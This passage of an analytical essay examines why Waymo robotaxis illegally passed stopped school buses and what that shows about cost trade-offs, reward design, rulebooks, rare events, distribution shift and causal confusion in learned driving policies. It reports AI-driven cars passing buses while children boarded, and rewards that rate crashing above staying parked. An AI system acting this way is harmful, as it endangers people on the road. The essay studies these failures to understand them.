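Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus two days later, and Talk1370 reports a further case on March 25, while children were boarding. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had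 significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements may be true. NHTSA is asking whether the November 2025 remedy was enough, while Waymo is describing its cars after another year of changes. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if someone has recorded the violation.

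### Why the counts differ

Published figures for the school-bus case vary because the people who produced them counted different things.

| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 vehicles | NHTSA, October 2025 | An estimate of the cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system |
| 3,067 vehicles | Waymo's recall report to NHTSA | Driverless-capable cars with software from the August 20 release up to the fix |
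| 2,895 vehicles | The Straits Times, November 2026 | Cars covered by the recall query |
| 12 citations | Waymo's recall report to NHTSA | Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled behaviour, September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| 19 violations | Austin ISD, November 2025 | All illegal passes known to the Austin district since August 2025 |
| 23 violations | Blad, January 2026 | A later count by the Austin district |
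| 9 violations | Blad, January 2026 | All cases known to the Atlanta district since May 2025 |

NHTSA estimated the number of vehicles at 2,000 before Waymo had supplied a figure. Waymo could count them exactly because it owns all the cars and knows which software each one runs. The recall query lists slightly fewer cars than the recall, perhaps because some had left service by then.

The difference between 12 and 19 is more informative. Waymo counted only citations it linked to one behaviour, while the Austin district counted every illegal pass, whatever the cause. Some of the districts' cases seem too early for the cause Waymo gave. The Austin cases began in the first week of school, in August, but the new release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes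 six cases there since May, three months before the release existed. The changed prediction therefore probably explains the increase Waymo noticed, but at least one other cause, such as signals hidden from the car's sensors, was present before that change and may have remained after the fix.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the remedy doesn't match the districts' figures. The districts had counted 25 cases by early December 2025, and Blad's totals from the end of January add only seven, so the agency must be using a larger or different set of incidents. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo about a wider range of behaviour than the recall covers, including passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm.

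It is also unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers, who break school bus laws very often. Waymo's chief safety officer claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they were perhaps ten times worse, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A proper comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars have encountered, which NHTSA asked the company for in December 2025. It also has to account for differences in how violations are detected. Austin's cameras catch them automatically, whereas in Atlanta, as Koopman points out, someone has to see the car and report it.

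### How a new prediction can reverse an action

A small example shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. It is an illustration and not Waymo's code. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus, and let *p* be the predicted probability that it is blocking the bus. Blocking the bus has a cost *C*_block, and driving past the active signals has a cost *C*_pass. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × *C*_block, so the car proceeds when

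*p* × *C*_block > *C*_pass.

Let *C*_block be 2 and *C*_pass be 1. If the old software predicts *p* = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.6 for waiting and 1 for passing, so the car waits. If a new release raises the prediction to 0.6, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 1.2 and the car drives past the children, although nobody has changed a rule or a penalty. The car's choice changes at *p* = *C*_pass / *C*_block = 0.5. A team that had only seen predictions of around 0.3 might not know that its cars were close to this threshold.

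The new prediction may be correct, since a car in front of a bus may really be in the bus's way. A more accurate predictor could then cause violations that a cruder one happened to prevent. Engineers who tested only the predictor's accuracy would record an improvement and miss these violations.

Raising the cost of passing may only make the car wait longer before it passes, because the cost of blocking someone usually grows with time. If *C*_pass is 3 and the cost of blocking stays at 2, waiting never costs more than passing, because *p* × 2 is never above 2. But if blocking costs 2 for every minute, then at *p* = 0.6 the car drives on after 3 / (0.6 × 2) = 2.5 minutes. A bus that is loading a wheelchair can easily take longer than that.

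### Rewards that favour a crash

Engineers who train a policy by reinforcement learning must also choose how heavily to penalize each outcome when they write the reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how well 19 research papers had done this. They studied ten in detail, and for nine of these they could estimate the reward for two simple trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

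It is easy to accidentally write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose the reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 4 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 4 = 1 point, more than the 0 points it would score by staying parked.

A larger penalty puts the two trips in the right order but may still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability *p* of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

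*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash),

where *G* is the total reward for a trip. With a collision penalty of 100 points, the 10 km trip gives 0 = 10*p* − 95(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.905. That means 9.5 completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 100 km. Under this reward, a car that crashed a little less often than that would be worth putting on the road.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The findings don't show how Waymo or any other company weighs its cars' aims against each other, but they do show that competent researchers can trade one aim against another at rates that hardly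 anyone would accept if they saw them worked out.

One argument for small penalties is that a policy that drives badly at the start of training may learn from a large penalty never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves, as long as the final value is one they would accept on a real road.

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the reward's weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may work only in the setting where the team tested it. If Waymo's software weighed its aims in a similar way, the August release could be an example, because a balance that worked with the old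 predictions may have failed with the new ones.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included terms that encouraged habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of results. One reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably.

These difficulties seem to have persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers still pay too little attention to reward design, and that the main challenges include combining a car's objectives and resolving conflicts between them. It adds that the same limitations affect the objective functions in modular systems, so a company can't avoid the problem by giving up reinforcement learning.

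### What a strict ranking costs

Designers can avoid setting an exchange rate by ranking the two aims strictly. If they rank staying stopped for a school bus above not blocking priority vehicles, the software compares the possible actions on the higher aim and uses the lower one only to break ties. Driving past the bus violates the higher aim and waiting does not, so the car waits whether *p* is 0.3, 0.6 or 1. Changing the prediction in a new release therefore does not change what the car does.

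The drawback of a strict ranking is that the car ignores the lower aim whenever the higher one is at stake. If a school bus breaks down with its lights flashing, the car will wait until somebody switches them off, even if an ambulance behind the car has no other way through. The designers could add an exception for ambulances, but they would have to think of it in advance, and the car could then pass a bus that was loading children if it mistakenly detected an ambulance.

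A strict ranking also works only if the car knows whether the higher aim applies. If the car stopped whenever there was any chance that the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, it would stop for parked buses and yellow vans, and might make little progress. The designers therefore need a probability threshold for stopping, or some other way to settle the doubt, and an error in either can defeat the ranking. In Austin on January 12, a human agent settled the doubt by answering "No". Driving past the bus then no longer appeared to violate anything, so even a perfect ranking of the two aims would have let the car go.

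### Rulebooks

A real car has many more than two aims. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for ranking them that they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. They define a *rule* as a function *r* that assigns a number *r*(*x*) ≥ 0 to every possible outcome *x*, where 0 means full compliance and higher numbers mean worse violations. An outcome covers the movements of everyone on the road. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds the car spends above the limit, and a rule against harm could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Scoring violations by severity lets the car favor a smaller violation when it can't avoid one.

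*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a *rulebook*, a finite set of rules with a priority order that may be incomplete. One rule may outrank another, or two rules may have equal rank or be incomparable. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. If every rule has its own rank, this amounts to a strict ranking. Designers can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, for example to trade comfort against travel time without letting either outweigh a child's safety.

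In one experiment, Censi and colleagues had a car plan a path around a stationary vehicle. When the clearance rule outranked the lane-keeping rule, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When they reversed the order, it stayed in its lane and passed close by. Either path might be right on some streets, and the order of the two rules can determine which one the car takes.

If nobody ranks two rules, the rulebook may not determine which outcome is better. In the school-bus example, waiting would violate the rule against blocking and driving on would violate the rule about the bus, so neither outcome would rank above the other. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they leave the car's software free to decide details that the designers don't care about. But two rules can also be unranked because nobody thought about them together, and the rulebook doesn't show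 which reason applies.

A program could at least list the unranked pairs of rules for people to review, although the list might be long. Censi and colleagues' production code had about 15 rules, which make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, even the one against scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. They would sort these rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which would rank any two rules from different groups. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 1,570 pairs within them would still need a decision.

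Changing a rulebook is also risky. Censi and colleagues prove that designers can add a rule below all the others without overturning any earlier preference between outcomes, but this guarantee doesn't cover a rule added higher up. A company that discovers it needs an important rule about school buses must therefore check again how the car behaves in situations it had already settled.

Strict priority can also give tiny differences too much influence. If a high-ranking rule required as much clearance as possible, the car would take any delay to gain another centimetre. Censi and colleagues avoid this by scoring clearance as max(0, *C*₀ − *l*), where *l* is the distance between the car's path and the obstacle and *C*₀ is the clearance required. Once the car keeps that distance, the rule is satisfied and lower-ranked rules can determine its path. Someone still has to choose *C*₀ or, as Censi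 and colleagues suggest, learn it from data.

A rulebook ranks outcomes, so the car still has to predict which outcome each of its possible actions will have. Censi and colleagues leave this prediction to the planner, which they treat as a black box. A wrong prediction could therefore lead the car to choose the wrong action even with a well-ordered rulebook.

Finally, someone needs the authority to rank the aims. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. They consider almost every priority open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

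### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model based on who is to blame for a collision. Censi and colleagues claim that a rulebook can fully capture this idea with two rules, one against collisions that are the car's fault and a lower-ranked one against collisions that others cause.

An experiment tested this ordering in a situation where a collision was unavoidable. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². Stopping would have taken 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres, so the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path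 gave the car more room to slow down before it hit the vehicle there. When the rulebook ranked collisions by fault, the planner stayed in its own lane and hit the vehicle travelling against the traffic.

The second choice makes legal sense, since the car keeps to its lane and the other driver is in the wrong, but it means hitting a vehicle at a higher speed than necessary. The people in both vehicles might well prefer the gentler collision, whoever was to blame. A manufacturer that has to pay for the collisions its cars cause has a reason to prefer the faster one, because the other driver is at fault. Avoiding blame and reducing the force of the collision are both sound aims, and the model again has to choose between them. It chooses to avoid blame.

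Ranking collisions by fault would also have done little to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to its recall, so the cars could have satisfied both collision rules while driving past the buses' stop arms. To make the cars wait, the designers would have needed a separate rule about school buses, ranked above the one about blocking priority vehicles.

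## Situations missing from the training data

A company could define its cars' scope completely, rank all its aims correctly and still see unintended actions, because a learned policy also has to acquire the right behaviour from its training data, and some situations will not be in that data. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on finding dangerous scenarios and describes the number a car may encounter as "virtually infinite". Many of those scenarios differ only in ways that don't affect what the car should do, so what matters in practice is how often a car meets one that calls for something it hasn't learned.

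### Why more recording still leaves gaps

Suppose that some type of event, such as a horse loose on a freeway, happens once per 10 million miles on average, and that a company has recorded 20 million miles. The company would expect to have recorded the event twice, but if such events happen independently of each other, the chance that it has recorded none is e⁻² ≈ 13.5%. Of 100 equally rare types of event, about 13.5 will be missing from the recordings. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week meets each type 0.2 times a week on average, so it meets one of the missing types about 13.5 × 0.2 = 2.7 times a week.

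Another 20 million miles of recording would reduce the number of missing types to about 1.8, and the fleet would then meet one of them roughly every three weeks. More recording helps much less with rarer events. If another 1,000 types each happen once per 100 million miles, about 819 of them are missing after the first 20 million miles, and the fleet meets a missing type 16 times a week. After 40 million miles, 670 are still missing, and the fleet meets one 13 times a week. How quickly more recording fills the gaps depends on how many very rare types there are, which nobody knows.

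Without that knowledge, the company can still estimate how often new types will appear by using a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It divides the number of types it has recorded exactly once by the miles recorded. In the example with 100 types, about 27 would appear exactly once in 20 million miles. That gives 1.35 new encounters per million miles, or 2.7 a week for this fleet, which matches the direct calculation. But the estimate depends on how engineers sort events into types. If they file horses and fallen mattresses together under "obstacle", the recordings will seem more complete than they are.

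Even a recorded event may have little effect on the policy, because imitation learning adds up a score over all the training examples, and most of them show routine driving. In the NVIDIA data used in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% turning and 3% changing lanes. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, used 541 million training examples from 5.6 million miles. If those miles were a random sample, an event that happens on average once per 10 million miles would have a 57% chance of being absent, and if it did occur, it would supply only a handful of the examples. Waymo filtered its recordings for interesting scenes, which probably makes such events less likely to be missing.

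Developers can also give rare scenes extra weight. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. But developers can do this only for events that someone has recorded or thought to simulate.

### Distribution shift

The arithmetic above assumes that the fleet drives on the same kinds of roads the company recorded, but often it doesn't. Let *p*(*o*, *a*) be the probability that a car encounters observation *o* and *a* is the right action. This equals *p*(*o*) × *p*(*a* | *o*), and either factor can differ between training and use. In *covariate shift*, the observations change, as when snow falls in a city the company recorded only in summer. In *concept shift*, a similar observation calls for a different action. An empty two-way street may look much the same in Boston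 and Singapore, but the car should drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore.

A shift can make an unchanged policy perform worse. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly in 0.1% of familiar situations and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is about 0.102%. If a move to a new city raises the unfamiliar share to 5%, the error rate rises to about 1.1%, more than ten times as high, and a test in the old city would not reveal the increase.

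Recording in the new city before launch reduces the shift, but weather, vehicles and road layouts keep changing. A policy's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar situations, even on a street the company has recorded many times.

### How an imitator's errors compound

Careful human drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few views from the edge. If a model trained to imitate these recordings steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge, it sees the road from an angle that is rare in the recordings. It is then more likely to make another error, which can take it further out.

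Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let a trip last *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the situations the *teacher* encounters. Then

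*J*(imitator) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *T*²ε.

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. At ten decisions a second, a trip of 100 decisions lasts ten seconds. If each error added one unit of cost and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be *T*ε = 0.1. Doubling the length of the trip doubles this expected cost but quadruples the *T*²ε bound.

The worst case arises when all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then allows a 10% chance of error at step 1. If that error ruins all 100 steps, the car loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps on average. If the car instead has a 0.001 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. A real car can often recover from a small drift, so its loss may be far below the worst case, but a low error rate on recorded human driving does not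 guarantee that it will be.

### Collecting corrections with DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A human drives first, and the learner trains on the recordings. Then the learner drives, and the human supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat the process. The data come to include the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to, along with the right response to each.

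After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *uT*ε + *O*(1),

where ε is now the error rate of the best policy on the situations that the learners reached. *O*(1) is a term that does not grow with *T*. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. With *u* = 1, *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the main term is 0.1, compared with 10 for ordinary imitation. The comparison is somewhat generous to DAgger, because the learners' situations are more varied than the teacher's and may be harder to learn.

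The improvement also depends on whether the teacher can recover from a wrong action. If the action sends the car off a cliff, even an excellent driver can't undo it, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound returns to *T*²ε.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. With ordinary imitation, more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and showed little about recovery. DAgger added one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., ordinary imitators often got stuck against obstacles. Their teacher had always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do when standing next to an obstacle.

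*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) reports a similar problem. The researchers tested their policy in the same place where they had collected their data, but on different days. It still made errors in situations that were less common there, such as tight spaces. These errors could grow because the policy had not learned to recover from them, so the researchers used DAgger to correct this.

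DAgger is difficult to use on public roads because it lets a partly trained policy get into dangerous situations. Developers can create those situations in simulation instead. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adapts existing driving models using simulated data about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The adapted models scored about as well in scenes outside that data as in the scenes used to generate it. Some of that robustness came from the original models, which also performed well in the new scenes before adaptation, while two simpler systems did much worse there.

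### Driving in an unfamiliar town

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) trained imitators in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to copy a program that had access to the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. The program added noise to its own steering and speed so that the recordings would include some recoveries. The imitators trained in one town in four kinds of weather, then drove in a second town in two new kinds. A trip succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision. The table gives the success rates of the best imitator, which trained on 10 hours of driving.

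| Traffic | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Moderate | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

New surroundings made little difference on empty streets. Traffic caused much more trouble, even in the familiar town, perhaps because other road users can appear in so many combinations.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained imitators on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results, especially in dense traffic and new surroundings. All the data came from the same small town, so the additional hours mostly repeated common situations. Across 12 training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%, so a comparison between two single runs may be unreliable.

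Later tests use real recordings, but often from the same cities as the training data. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard procedure for nuScenes, a public data set from Boston and Singapore, is to train and test models in both cities. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) argues that this overlap inflates the scores of end-to-end systems.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model trained only on data from Boston. In Boston, 0.01% of its planned paths led to a collision, compared with 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The Boston rate is so close to zero that the ratios may be unreliable, but the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's also grew, from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Letting the model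 adapt during the test reversed between 8% and 45.5% of the increase in collision rate.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) found a smaller effect on nuPlan, a public data set from four cities. A planner fine-tuned on the three American cities had an average error of 5.93 in Singapore, compared with 5.40 for a version trained on Singapore but not Boston. Leaving Singapore out therefore raised the error by only about 10%. The effect may have been smaller because this planner was trained on several cities, while SparseDrive was trained only on Boston. Singapore, the only one of the four cities where traffic keeps left, was still much harder than Boston for both versions.

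Both tests were *open-loop*. The researchers compared a planned path with a recording, and the model's choices did not affect what it saw next, so errors could not compound. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces later.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The component that controls the car had trained in only one town, although the larger networks that supply its input had trained on all the towns in the test. In two towns new to that component, the car completed 84.3% and 94.4% of its routes, compared with 94.0% in the familiar town. On longer routes it still completed 85.4%, but it hit so many vehicles and ran so many red lights that its overall score was 2.96 out of 100. An older system completed only 12.7% but scored higher, at 5.98, largely because it stood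 still.

A developer may not need recordings of human driving in a new city to prepare a policy for it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy from Singapore that its developers adapted to Boston and Pittsburgh with a reward function, using no recorded driving from either city. The adapted policy did much better in both cities than the original. This method makes it easier to prepare for a city the company has chosen, but it does not prepare the policy for strange events that nobody has put into the simulation.

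### Blocked roads and painted walls

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests such events with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other changes a single feature of it. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales might block both lanes. The changed routes cover 17 types of scenario. Because the rest of the route stays the same, any drop in performance should come from the change.

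The success rates of seven learned driving models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. The success rate of a hand-written program with full information about the simulated world fell by only 1.8%. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended this program to handle the new scenarios, so its result shows that the scenarios were solvable, not that hand-written rules generalize better.

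Perception errors explain only some of the failures. One of the learned models, PlanT 2.0, received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. When a vehicle blocked the whole road, another model, TransFuser++, detected it and still planned to drive at full speed. Its training data rarely included a car stopping and waiting because there was no way through.

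In the most extreme scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero. One adjusted its path to follow the printed road. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it, but it drove into the wall too.

Printed walls are a rare hazard, and CARLA reproduces real streets poorly. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to real cars. The blocked road is more worrying, because a fallen tree or a jackknifed truck can block any route, and the car only needs to stop.

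### Measuring scenario coverage

If developers knew which situations were missing from their data, they could record or simulate them. Measures of *scenario coverage* are meant to identify these gaps. *SCOUT*, by Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) of Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, defines coverage as how fully a data set includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in a system's operational design domain (ODD).

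To count the situations in driving recordings, one method uses a list of 95 types of conflict from a large study of human drivers, such as rear-end impacts and turns across another vehicle's path. Software searches the recordings for signals such as sharp braking or a short distance to another object, and cuts out scenes of about ten seconds. People label some of these scenes by type of conflict. A model that interprets images and text learns from those labels and applies them to more scenes. Finally, a smaller model learns to predict the labels from features that the car's perception software has already computed, so it needs little enough computation to run on large data sets.

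Developers can then see that they have, for example, thousands of rear-end conflicts and only three head-on ones. But the method can't count a type that isn't on the list. The list covers crashes and near-crashes, so a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without endangering anyone doesn't clearly fit any type on it. The way scenes are chosen can also exclude the most important cases. If a car fails to notice a hazard but happens to miss it by a safe distance, it may never brake, and the software may discard the scene. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that the small model can also repeat the larger one's labelling errors.

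Another approach is to count how often each driving condition appears. Naumann and colleagues checked that the road types, light and road surfaces in their data matched a target based on real driving. About 4% of the recordings came from rural roads, 9% from night-time and 5% from snow or ice. With 8,192 hours of driving, each condition is well represented. But if the three were independent, only about 1.5 hours would be from snowy or icy rural roads at night. The real figure may be higher, since winter nights are long. A developer who looked only at the separate percentages would not notice how little data covered the combination.

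A high coverage figure is also weak evidence that the car will act correctly. The blocked-road scenario would count as covered after a single recording, but one recording might not teach a policy to stop. Coverage measures can still guide the next round of recording.

### Whether larger end-to-end models close the gap

Some developers expect much of this problem to shrink as models and data sets grow. Naumann and colleagues set out the case for end-to-end driving. Separate modules lose information when they pass results between them, and their errors can add up. A single network trains towards one objective, so developers may be able to improve the whole system just by adding data and computing power.

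Baniodeh and colleagues supply the strongest published evidence for scale. They trained 84 models of different sizes on Waymo's data, then had the best ones drive in a closed-loop simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures η fell with the computing power *C* used in training, roughly as

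η = *aC*ᵇ + *K*,

where *b* is negative and *K* is a floor that extra computing does not remove. To use ten times as much computing power efficiently, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and the data set about 2.8 times larger. Baniodeh and colleagues call scale a "key lever" for improving driving. They also caution that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a law, and that *K* may partly reflect the limits of their data.

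Their result doesn't favour end-to-end driving in particular, because the models received a description of the road, the traffic lights and nearby road users rather than raw images. Waymo's cars also have the separate checking layer, so the company doesn't rely on scale alone.

*DriveZero* (2026) reports the first end-to-end model to score above the recorded human driver on one version of NAVSIM, a test based on real driving data. The model learned from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 95.8 to the human's 94.8, mainly because it drove more efficiently. But each run of the teacher's test lasted only four seconds, which leaves little time for errors to compound, and a better average score need not mean better behaviour in rare situations. *DriveZero* also reports the strongest results on a closed-loop test, without any training for that test.

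Naumann and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They trained end-to-end models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested them in places absent from the training data. The error in the predicted position after three seconds kept falling, but ever more slowly. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and 5% would take 273,000. For *x* hours of data, their fitted curve for the error, scaled so that its highest value is 1, is

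0.543 + 1.358*x*^(−0.396).

At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.581, and unlimited data could lower it by at most 6.6%, to 0.543. This limit is specific to that model, however. A larger model reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, which supports the developers' view that data and model size should grow together.

In closed-loop simulation, the gains stopped much earlier. The cars only had to stay in their lane on two highways with little traffic, but the distance they drove before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km once the training data reached 256 hours. Another 32-fold increase in data didn't help, and neither did a larger planning component. Naumann and colleagues partly blame compounding errors, and recommend DAgger or training in closed loop. Their model was simple and the simulator's images differed from real ones, so the best current systems may not show the same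 plateau. NVIDIA sells chips and simulation software to carmakers, so it has no obvious reason to understate the value of scale.

Gerstenecker and colleagues, who work at a university, are more sceptical. They argue that driving models memorize regularities in their data, and that this doesn't show up in tests that reuse the training scenarios. One of the seven models they tested, SimLingo, builds on a network trained on large amounts of images and text, which might have given it a general concept of an obstacle. Its success rate still fell from 79.3% to 55%, a larger relative drop than most of the others had. Developers can fairly reply that all these models learned to drive from a narrow range of simulated scenarios, and that a fleet's recordings are far more varied.

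The disagreement is about whether a larger model can handle a type of event that is absent from its data, and neither scaling study tested that directly. Waymo's study counted failures across a mixture of scenarios, while NVIDIA's tested models in places left out of the training data. A model's average result can improve a lot because it gets better at ordinary merges and turns, even if it still drives into every fully blocked road. A more direct test would remove one type of event, such as blocked roads, from a very large data set, train models of several sizes on the rest, and compare how often each one stops when it meets a blocked road.

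## Training data that fit more than one rule

Two different policies can fit the recordings equally well, even when the recordings cover all the relevant scenes. The right behaviour is then *underdetermined by the data*. More recording will eventually capture a rare scene, such as a horse on a freeway, but more data of the same kind can't distinguish between the two policies. Training still returns one of them, and which one may depend on the network's design or on the random numbers that start its training, neither of which was chosen with the behaviour in mind.

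### A car that brakes for its own brake light

Suppose a company trains a model to imitate human drivers using 1,000 frames of video that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

| Person ahead | Brake light | Driver's action | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | Drives on | 970 |
| Yes | On | Brakes | 30 |
| Yes | Off | None recorded | 0 |
| No | On | None recorded | 0 |

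Every frame fits both a *person rule*, under which the car brakes when someone is ahead, and a *light rule*, under which it brakes when the light is on. If each rule assigns probability 0.99 to the action it favours, both get the same imitation score, 1,000 × ln 0.99 ≈ −10.05. The scores would stay equal after another million frames like these.

The two rules lead to very different driving on the road. When a car that follows the light rule approaches a person, its light is off because it hasn't braked yet. The car therefore keeps driving, the light stays off, and the car never brakes.

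In a sense, the data here are also missing a situation, one where a person is ahead and the light is off. But the driver can't supply it by driving more, because braking turns the light on. Other cases are harder to separate from missing data. With children and school-zone signs, for example, a few recordings of children away from a sign would show which of the two to slow down for, so the problem becomes one of rare events.

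An engineer can distinguish the person rule from the light rule by disconnecting the light. If the driver still brakes for a person, that single frame is 99 times as probable under the person rule (0.99) as under the light rule (0.01).

A small delay in the light can make this problem worse. Suppose the light follows the brake by one frame, and the 1,000 frames contain one stop. The light rule is then wrong in two frames (0.2%), one when the braking starts and one when it ends. A network that has to find people in the images might well be wrong in 1%. Training will then produce a network that follows the light rule, and that rule will still seem better when the company tests it on recordings it kept out of training.

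### Causal confusion

The brake-light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means that a policy responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. In the paper's version of the example, covering the dashboard makes the car drive well, so the policy with less information performs better.

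Extra information can make a policy worse when it contains a trace of the driver's previous action. People hold the brake for many frames, so the last action predicts the next one very well. In the recordings, the last action came from a person who had looked at the road, but in use it comes from the policy itself, so copying it only prolongs whatever the policy was already doing. A person ahead is a reason to brake whoever is driving. De Haan and colleagues therefore want the policy to match *p*(*a* | do(*o*)), the probability that the expert would take action *a* if someone set the observation to *o* by hand. Ordinary imitation matches *p*(*a* | *o*), which includes the coincidences in the recordings.

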